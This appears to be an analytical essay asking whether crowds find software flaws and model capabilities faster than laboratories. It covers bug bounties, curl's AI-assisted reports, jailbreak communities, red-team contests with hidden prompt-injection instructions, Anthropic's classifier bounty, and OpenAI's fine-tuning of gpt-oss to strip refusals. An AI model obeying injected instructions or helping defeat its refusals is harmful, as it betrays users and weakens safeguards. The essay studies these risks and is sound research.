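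The flaws hunters find also differ from the ones attackers use. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 in Chromium affected stable releases, and 71% were of high severity, compared with 45% of the outsiders' reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outsiders rarely reported on. These samples are small, and the count depends heavily on the method. The 2021 study counted 170 in Chromium by searching its database for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". Still, a crowd that finds many flaws may miss the ones that matter most, and the same could be true of people who test models out of curiosity.

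### Are bounty hunters amateurs?

Most people who take part in bounties do so only occasionally. Hata and colleagues identified 2,504 people who had contributed to 82 bounties, and about 60% of them had received only one reward. The share varies, however. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined a platform for website flaws where about 19% of participants had disclosed only one flaw. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's bounties never find a product bug.

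A small group of participants finds many of the bugs. Hata and colleagues found that the most active 20% of participants in their data earned 64% of the bounties. Walshe and Simpson found that the top 100 users of HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of its almost 72,000 vulnerability reports, or about 57%, and that the top five alone had submitted nearly 10%. The rewards can be large. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The person at the top of its leaderboard earned $811,000, according to VPN Central's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*, which credits the figure to SecurityWeek.

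Bug hunters seem to have to work hardest on browsers. Hata and colleagues surveyed seven active contributors. The four who worked on many different targets spent at most half a day on a typical bug, while the three who concentrated on projects such as Chromium and Firefox usually spent days. One of those three described a few hours of personal effort and "days or weeks of computer time". In 2024 Google received 337 unique, valid reports of security bugs in Chrome, one of the most widely used programs in the world, and paid only 137 people for their work on it (Google, 2025).

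Some of these people could work for the companies if they wanted to. SecurityWeek reported that by 2013 Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three regular participants in their bounties. Google also invites selected hunters to events, and one on its cloud products in June 2025 led to 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards.

Higher rewards affect skilled hunters far more than casual ones. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues found that reports of such flaws rose from one to about ten every three months. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Experienced hunters also found more of these flaws. The researchers had only six months of data after the change, and Google opened a separate bounty for its cloud products during that time. When they left out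 cloud products, the number of most valuable finds still rose, but the total number of finds did not.

Wang and colleagues think the pattern fits two kinds of participant. "Incidental" researchers come across a bug while using a product for something else, and "professional" ones treat looking for bugs as a significant activity. Incidental researchers are the majority, and they report what they find whether or not the reward goes up.

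This matters for the search model, which gave every amateur the same small chance of success. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 amateurs are as good as the laboratory's experts, each with a 1 in 200 chance of success per day. Over 30 days, these 100 can expect 15 finds, while the other 9,900 together can expect three. The laboratory's 20 experts can also expect three. This crowd finds far more than the laboratory because it contains five times as many experts.

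The less active 80% of participants in Hata and colleagues' data still earned 36% of the bounties, and no company could have known in advance which of them would succeed. But the records mostly show that opening a search to everyone is a good way to reach skilled outsiders whom nobody has hired. They are much weaker evidence that large numbers of unskilled people find difficult things. It is uncertain whether skilled outsiders would turn up for an open-weight model, since a hobbyist who discovers a dangerous capability in downloaded weights usually gets no reward.

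### From software flaws to model capabilities

Bug bounties and open-weight releases both let a crowd search something that staff have usually examined first. It is therefore reasonable to expect the search of an open-weight model, like a bounty, to have an early rush, depend on a few very good searchers, and produce some finds of a kind that staff tend to miss.

One large difference is that a software flaw has a clear test. An engineer can run a test case and see the browser crash. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires bug hunters to supply a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward. Google had received more Chrome bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. It now prefers short reports that contain a "reproducer", an input or program that triggers the bug, plus whatever else its engineers need to confirm it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps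 Bug Bounty Programs*.

Few dangerous capabilities can be demonstrated the way a software bug can, with a test case that lets others reproduce it. Hacking skill comes closest, because a tester can check whether the model's attack works on a real program, while instructions for a biological weapon are far harder to check. Bug bounty hunters also learn from having reports rejected, and people who test a model on their own don't get that feedback.

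Browser flaws also differ from model capabilities in number and breadth. A browser contains thousands of small, separate mistakes, so two groups can search for years and find few of the same ones. A model probably has only a handful of dangerous capabilities, each affecting many tasks, so a laboratory that tests for hacking with reasonable care is unlikely to miss the skill altogether, though it may underestimate how much better tools or further training could improve it. Low overlap between the browser flaws that staff and outsiders find is therefore a poor guide to how many capabilities a laboratory will overlook.

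A company can also use rewards to direct bounty hunters toward particular kinds of flaws. In October 2026, Google quadrupled the base rewards for memory-safety flaws in Chrome, partly reversing earlier cuts (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). Nobody has comparable influence over the people who download an open-weight model, and those people may not be interested in the capabilities that worry governments most.

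The most important difference is that Google can repair Chrome for nearly everyone once a hunter reports a flaw, whereas nobody can repair downloaded weights this way. Each repair leaves attackers with one flaw fewer, and it matters little if the hunter found the flaw years after the code was written, provided that no attacker found it earlier. With open-weight models, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as software makers who patch the programs a model can attack, or companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They need time to do this, and a hobbyist who posts a working method online gives it to attackers the same day.

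## Open source code: Heartbleed, and curl from 2019 to 2026

Unlike bug bounties, which pay people to search, open source projects publish their code and mostly hope that people will search it for free. This makes the projects more like an open-weight release. The programmer Eric Raymond made the classic case for this approach in the essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond meant that if enough people test a program and work on its code, somebody will soon identify almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it.

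Raymond's testers mostly find bugs by using the program and noticing that something has gone wrong. Ordinary use doesn't reveal many security flaws, because the program works normally until someone attacks it. It often doesn't reveal a model's dangerous capabilities either. People can use a model to write emails for months without learning whether it can break into a network.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open source library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back to show that the connection is still open. The code never checked the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory,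 which might include passwords or the site's private encryption key.

The flaw, later named Heartbleed, shipped in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014, almost 25 months later. The internet company Netcraft estimated that it affected about half a million websites. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and engineers at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon had found it independently within days of each other. Mehta was auditing OpenSSL's code, and the Codenomicon engineers were improving their own testing tool. All of them were security professionals from outside the OpenSSL project.

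Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but few people seem to have looked. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's largest companies depended on it. In the search formula, n counts only the days people spend searching, so allowing anyone to search does not by itself increase n.

A defender of Raymond could fairly reply that too few people were examining OpenSSL's code for his claim to apply. But that makes the claim hard to use, because nobody knows in advance how many people are examining a given piece of code. An open-weight model's download count doesn't show how many people are examining the model, either. Publishing OpenSSL's code did let two outside teams examine it without asking anyone's permission.

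### curl's bounty and the false reports

curl is a small open source program, with a library called libcurl, that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, about thirty billion installations in all by its developers' estimate. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described its security reports in unusual detail on the blog daniel.haxx.se.

The project opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. When Stenberg announced its end in January 2026, he counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and a little over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 per flaw. Checking the reports was a greater burden than paying the rewards. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the project had received almost 600 reports by that September, and seven experienced maintainers handled them. One of them usually replied within an hour, and several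 then spent between a few hours and a few days working out whether the claim was true.

For years more than 15% of the reports were real. In 2025 the number of reports roughly doubled and the confirmation rate fell below 5%. Many people sent what Stenberg calls "AI slop", plausible text they had generated with a language model and apparently not checked. If a report takes four hours to check, finding one real flaw takes about 27 hours at a confirmation rate of 15% and more than 80 hours at a rate below 5%.

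A larger crowd probably found fewer real flaws in curl in 2025 than in 2024. Stenberg's later comparisons between years imply about 80 reports in 2024 and twice that in 2025. At the confirmation rates he gives, that is around twelve real flaws in 2024 and eight or fewer in 2025.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It also began taking reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg conceded that taking reports there was a mistake. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

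### Better tools, better reports

The reports that arrived from March onwards were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from April, Stenberg put the confirmation rate at 15–16%, the same as in 2024 or slightly higher. More of the remaining reports described real bugs that weren't security flaws. Almost every reporter was now using AI. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to the blog's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

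The confirmation rate was back at its old level, so the number of real flaws found rose in step with the number of reports, to four or five times what it had been. According to a later post on daniel.haxx.se, 81 vulnerabilities have been confirmed so far in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty produced in almost seven years.

Ending the rewards might explain part of the improvement, since it removed a reason to send in junk, but it can't easily explain why the number of reports doubled. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, though he admits the poll was unscientific. Better models are the most likely cause. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws on CyberGym at the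 start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

"Anyone with time and some experimental spirits can find security problems now," Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In the search model, p rose sharply for people who previously had almost no chance of finding a flaw. They searched without being paid, which is some reason to think that people would also search open-weight models without a bounty. But credit for a published flaw may be reward enough, and hobbyists who test language models have no equally well-established way to earn such credit.

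The many new searchers are not fully independent of one another. Stenberg receives very detailed duplicate reports that he thinks people would not have produced on their own. He has also noticed that whenever curl publishes a batch of flaws and fixes, many researchers immediately feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes.

### Who found the flaws of October 2026?

Stenberg announced on 7 October, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), that the next release would fix 22 security flaws. Two more turned up within days, so the release of 14 October fixed 24, a record for a single release cycle, by Stenberg's count in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. The maintainers rated one of the first 22 high, the second-highest of the project's four severity levels, and all the others low.

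The serious flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. It occurs when curl uploads a file of about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server. The server pauses and resets the upload in a way that leaves curl with a pointer to memory it has released. curl then stores data from the server in that memory, and the pointer can lead it to run the attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a real attack would most likely just crash the program, since taking it over requires precise knowledge of the victim's system.

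In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg credits the discovery to Luna Tong of Anthropic, who used OSS Scanner, the company's AI service for finding flaws in open source code. Tong supplied a complete working demonstration that others could run. The curl team received the report on 15 September, confirmed it within hours and published a fix 29 days later, after cutting two weeks from its release schedule.

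The flaw had been in every release since February 2025, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026). The public therefore had the code for 19 months. During the last six of those months, people with good AI tools were sending in reports at a record rate, but an employee of a leading AI laboratory found the flaw first.

Most of the minor flaws in that release also came from professionals. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, with finding 35 published curl flaws in about a year, more than any other group or person. He links to an announcement in whose title the company claims 18 of the flaws in the October release. AISLE (2026) also claims six of the 18 flaws in the June release, including the oldest ever reported in curl. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs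 After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), Fort attributes to the company another six of the ten flaws that were pending just before the September release.

In total, one firm found 30 of the 52 flaws in three releases. As in the bug bounties, a few skilled outsiders made many of the crowd's discoveries.

### What Mythos found and missed

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and on 6 May sent Stenberg the model's report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

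Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. He acknowledged that the comparison was a little unfair, because the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

Later finds show that the scan had missed a good deal. It found no memory-safety flaws, although the one that Tong reported in September was already in the code. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports by the next day. Within days, curl's maintainers accepted six of them as real flaws, all of low severity. Fort, who works for AISLE, presents this as a six-to-nil win, but nobody has published how much effort went into each scan.

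| Search of curl in 2026 | Flaws claimed | Flaws confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| AISLE, late August | 29 | at least 6 | at least 21% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

An empty result from a capable model is therefore poor evidence that nothing is left to find. The same elicitation gap can affect a laboratory that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic made the model, but a small company with a different system found more in the same code a day later. Anthropic's discovery in September, after its scan in May, might be due to a better model, a better harness or more time spent. The cause is unknown, since Anthropic does not appear to say which models OSS Scanner uses.

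Mythos had much more striking results in other projects. When Anthropic announced the model, it reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also reported a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Over the six months to October, the company's latest models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software.

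These finds count against Raymond's claim, because OpenBSD's and FFmpeg's code had been public all along. They also suggest that the modest result of the May scan was due more to the state of curl's code than to Mythos's limits. Years of testing, and then the earlier AI tools, had already removed most of the flaws that were easy to find. But the 29,000 candidates may not all be real flaws. If only 11% were, as in the November scan of curl, there would be about 3,200. The true share is probably higher, since few projects are as clean as curl.

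### Checking becomes the bottleneck

curl's maintainers had closed their bounty because of false reports. By the summer the true ones were wearing them out. Somebody has to reproduce each real flaw, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. Stenberg wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on this, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

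The project therefore accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with support contracts, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg later wrote on daniel.haxx.se that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and he reported no emergencies. However, anyone else who found a flaw during the pause had to wait up to 33 days before the maintainers would look at it. The serious flaw of September was in the released code throughout the pause.

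The break did not last. By late October about ten reports a day were arriving, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. From 26 October the project told people to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Stenberg admitted in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix ships, but he hoped that more people would help check and fix the flaws.

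To some extent they have. *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* reports that Stenberg had accepted code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and that newcomers were submitting fixes for reported bugs. Many of them also use AI, so he now spends more time reviewing their work. A crowd can shorten the queue of bugs this way, but someone with experience still has to approve the fixes.

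The OSS Scanner results show that much of this work remains even when the searcher is good. curl joined the service after Tong's discovery, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), reports that 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. He considered the reports high in quality but much too long, and thought they labelled findings as vulnerabilities far too readily.

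The maintainers had also raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which makes the 11% hard to compare with earlier figures. That figure also leaves out other useful findings, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Eleven of those problems were still open two weeks later. When another 25 findings arrived in early December, the project postponed them until after its next release, for which it already had 19 confirmed flaws to publish (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*).

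Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. In six months, its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand, and at that pace the rest would take almost two more years. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, projects that sign up get reports straight from the models, without human review. They hear about flaws sooner but must check the reports themselves.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, pooled money from technology companies to pay people who found flaws in open source software. HackerOne, which ran the program, stopped accepting new submissions to it in late March 2026 because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than open source projects could fix them. Only two months earlier, curl had ended its own bounty because too few of the reports it received were real.

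### What carries over to language models

If AI tools help people search for model capabilities as much as they help them search code, they will change the race between laboratories and crowds. In the worked example, each expert had a 1 in 200 chance per day of finding a given capability, and each amateur had a 1 in 100,000 chance. If new tools raised these chances to 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 amateurs would average ten finds on their first day with the weights, while the laboratory's 20 experts would average one every five days. A laboratory that searched for 30 days before release would still find the capability first almost every time. But if it skipped the search or looked in the wrong place, the public might find the capability within hours of release.

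Better tools will probably help find some dangerous capabilities more than others. A model that searches code for flaws can often run an attack and see whether the program crashes, so it can discard many of its mistakes before anyone reads them. It can't test ideas for biological weapons this way, so a crowd with better tools might produce thousands of convincing claims that no one could safely check.

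curl also has a small team that knows the code, usually answers within an hour and decides what is real. Few open-weight models have anything comparable for claims about dangerous capabilities. The developer may be in another country and may not have published a safety framework, and a government institute with a handful of specialists can't test every alarming post. A hobbyist could be the first to find something serious and still have to wait for anyone competent to look at it.

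## Jailbreak communities and public contests

Jailbreaking, the effort to get past a language model's refusals, is the closest thing to a public bug hunt for these models. It started within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and has grown from online groups into contests with cash prizes. It is the best-documented case of a crowd working on language models, because organisers and researchers counted the people, attempts and successes.

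### The first year of jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared up to December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these shared only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most of the people involved were amateurs.

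A small group of 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared about nine each, or roughly 250 in total, about 18% of the collection if none were duplicates. The most productive account posted 36 over 250 days.

Most jailbreaks soon disappeared. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording, and nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 largest lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. At most about 260 of the 803 accounts therefore contributed to the longest-lasting jailbreaks. People probably copied the jailbreaks that worked, so a family's size is partly a result of its success.

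Good jailbreaks did not always spread quickly. The earliest large family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Another family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. The delay used up time that could have gone towards a response.

OpenAI was also slow to react. Five jailbreaks worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time.

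### DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, tested eight models from several companies. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts.) The three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, 2% of the total, because the event was too short and crowded for anyone to pull far ahead.

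The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance. The most popular was to extract a hidden credit card number, and the next was to make a model get arithmetic wrong. Others were to make it invent a law or claim to be human. A model that fails at arithmetic is less capable than its users expect, so many of these successes revealed missing capabilities rather than dangerous ones. The safeguards also varied, as some companies supplied research models with little safety training, according to the contest's final report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

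The 2024 contest is more relevant because participants could report any kind of flaw and its target, OLMo, was an open-weight model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people filed 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. To win a reward, they had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card, the developer's description of what the model is for and how well it performs.

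The judges sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw was insignificant, usually a single example of a known kind of failure. Most reports concerned ways past the safeguards, and the organisers had made these easier to find by setting OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended.

On the first day the judges paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped paying the lower rate of $50 for them. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why, with reasoning that fits the search formula. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, anyone can expect to find a failure in about 100 tries. The judges paid $500 for showing that a model fails systematically, which takes many examples and an argument.

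Some participants learned to do this with help. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, talked with the judges several times, and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. A researcher from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single report. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner describes how they also started with a jailbreak, then turned to what the model card left out. The winning report showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist, and the Allen Institute changed the card as a result.

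The judges could afford this much coaching for 200 reports, but curl's maintainers could not have coached everyone who wrote to them.

### 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in breaking AI systems, ran a much larger one with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were agents built on 22 models, and the organisers specified 44 harmful behaviours to induce, such as leaking a patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. They shared $171,800 in prizes. The success rate per attempt was therefore

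62,000 / 1,800,000 ≈ 3.4%,

or about one in 29. (The paper's own figure of 12.7% is higher because it counts user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.) Contestants induced every one of the behaviours, and no model withstood them.

Several of the 22 models had not yet been released. A crowd can therefore start work before release if the developer invites it, so laboratories don't necessarily get a head start. But contestants have only the access that the contest's website gives them. They can't fine-tune the model or build their own harness for it, as people can with published weights.

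*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports how successes were spread among participants in a later contest. Contestants had to hide instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email, and get the agent to follow them without telling its user. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

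The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successes. If these were largely the same people, they each made nearly 4,800 attempts on average and succeeded about 150 times, while the other 414 each made about 80 attempts and succeeded two or three times. Both groups would then have had about the same success rate per attempt, and the leaders would have succeeded more often because they made about 60 times as many attempts. The leaders may still have been more skilled if they spent more of their time on the harder models.

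The attacks that worked most widely do reflect skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that each worked, with small changes, on several models and in at least three scenarios. In four of these families, a single person wrote all the attacks, with a different person for each family. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Success also varied by model, with 8.5% of attempts working against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, a contestant would need about 34 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success against Gemini and about 600 against Claude. With 80 attempts, the typical casual participant would probably never have got past Claude. All the contestants together made 12,000 attempts on Claude and induced only 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds.

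Unlike in the bug bounties, successes in this contest kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end. One likely reason is that the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could change a few words in an attack that worked and score again. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries.

Sign-up figures are an even poorer guide to how many people are searching. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes another contest in which 504 people registered but only 217 solved any of the 11 tasks. About a third of those 217 solved all of them.

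### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has asked outsiders several times to break its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In a bounty and then a public demonstration, participants tried to make a Claude model answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bounty, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement, lasted two months and tested a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten set questions.

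HackerOne, which ran the bounty, received 800 applications. Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 took part. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses participant surveys to estimate that they worked about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. No participant found a universal jailbreak.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels with one question each. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent some 300,000 messages. That person needed more than one jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that by the end, four teams out of 339 participants had earned $55,000, and one of them had passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

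This is good evidence that a crowd can be fast. The crowd put in 3,700 hours in less than one working week, while a team of 20 working eight hours a day would need more than four. But the result doesn't show that the crowd needed fewer hours than experts would have. It is also unclear why the demonstration was broken when the bounty system was not, because the first person to succeed was allowed to use several jailbreaks and the system was no longer the same prototype.

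### Crowds, experts and automated attackers

Nobody seems to have compared an open crowd, a hired expert team and an automated attacker on the same model with the same amount of time. Each existing comparison covers part of this, and automated attackers did better in the more recent ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) still described people as often the most effective attackers, and said they consistently outperformed automated methods in tests of leading models. Its experiments included a contest for human attackers, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

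*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time on Crucible, a website of AI hacking challenges, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. People who succeeded by hand were often quicker, though. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and those users may have succeeded more often because they were better hackers.

By July 2026, *GPT-Red* (2026) had reported a stronger result with a model that learned to attack other models by practising against them. On tasks it had not trained on, the model had a higher average success rate than any existing method and substantially outperformed human red-teamers. According to a footnote, this does not make it universally better than people.

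Some contests are now automated. In one held in March and April 2026, entrants submitted programs that attacked or defended a model without further help. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 21 attacking and 20 defending entries, which fought 18,422 scored battles on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Such a crowd is tiny, but each member's program can make thousands of attempts.

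Comparing crowds with experts is harder. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against hidden instructions, seven hired experts spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 (13%) worked on at least one model. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it, and 13% of their submissions also succeeded. The match is probably a coincidence, because the tasks and models differed and each expert attack could succeed on any of several models. Still, these results give no sign that the experts were hundreds of times better than the crowd, as the worked example assumed.

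The experts cost about $20,000, or $52 per success. The contest paid $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per success, but as with bug bounties, that figure excludes the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing.

If the most successful contestants owe their results mainly to persistence, automated attackers could greatly reduce the crowd's advantage, because a laboratory can run them day and night before release. The laboratory would still need people for new kinds of attack, such as those that four contestants contributed to the later Gray Swan contest.

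### Does getting past a refusal reveal a capability?

All these counts measure whether people can get models to do forbidden things, and they provide very little evidence about what the models are capable of. In most of the contests the organisers chose the targets, so contestants could only confirm that a model would do something its developer already knew it could do. The medical agent in the 2025 Gray Swan contest had a tool for looking up any patient and an instruction to use it only for the current one. Contestants needed ingenuity to make the agent break that rule, but its ability to open medical records was already known.

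*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's later tests, in which an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic must therefore have obtained the information itself before it could score anyone else's attempt. Under this threshold, a successful jailbreak can also produce a much worse answer than the model is capable of, so someone who relies on jailbreaks may underestimate the model.

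Shen and colleagues, who studied early jailbreaks, counted a success when a model gave a specific answer to a forbidden question. They did not test whether any instructions the model gave would work. Jailbreaks succeeded most often on political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. OpenAI restricted these topics as a matter of policy, and nobody would have been surprised that a language model could write about them.

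In the crowd's defense, outsiders working on closed models have to get past refusals before they can look for dangerous capabilities. Someone without special access to Claude can't find out how much it knows about nerve agents until they beat the classifiers, and the 3,700 hours in Anthropic's demonstration went only toward doing that. A laboratory with a version that doesn't refuse can start testing on the first day.

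Getting past refusals takes almost no effort with open-weight models. Dolly, an open model from 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without a jailbreak. When a newer model does refuse, people can usually download a version that doesn't. Refusals are therefore a poor explanation if the public fails to find dangerous capabilities in open-weight models.

The 2024 DEF CON contest partly tests whether people who get past a model's refusals then find dangerous capabilities. Participants repeatedly beat OLMo's safeguards, could report anything they liked, and could earn ten times as much for showing a systematic problem. McGregor and colleagues describe new jailbreaks and bad legal advice among the results, but no dangerous capability that the Allen Institute had missed.

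That is only weak evidence against the reply. OLMo was less advanced than GPT-4 and may have had no such capability. The event lasted two days, and most participants typed into a web page instead of modifying the weights. A fair test would need a stronger model, several months, and prizes for showing that the model can do more than its developer reported. OpenAI's public contest on gpt-oss-20b, in which participants looked for problems that nobody had yet identified, came closer to that.

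## gpt-oss: the developer's worst-case test and the public's search

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. On release day, the company offered the public $500,000 in prizes for finding problems in the smaller one. These two efforts are probably the closest thing to a direct comparison between a laboratory and a crowd, although the two groups had different models, resources and instructions.

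### OpenAI's worst case

Developers of open models had usually tested the version they were about to release and reported how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can retrain the released model. The OpenAI team therefore fine-tuned its own model to be as harmful as possible and then measured what it could do, a method called malicious fine-tuning.

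The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Very few hobbyists could afford that much computing. If a high-end chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours that gpt-oss-120b took to train.

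The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. The researchers also trained two specialised versions. They trained one, with access to a web browser, to answer biology questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player must recover hidden text from a vulnerable program or system.

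OpenAI also tracks a third danger, that a model could speed up AI research and so help improve itself. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for this because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training wouldn't get it there. They didn't target autonomous replication either.

### How dangerous did the model become?

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level. The results below come from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

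| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Above their 20% |
| Little-known practical biology | One point higher | Below their consensus score of 80% |
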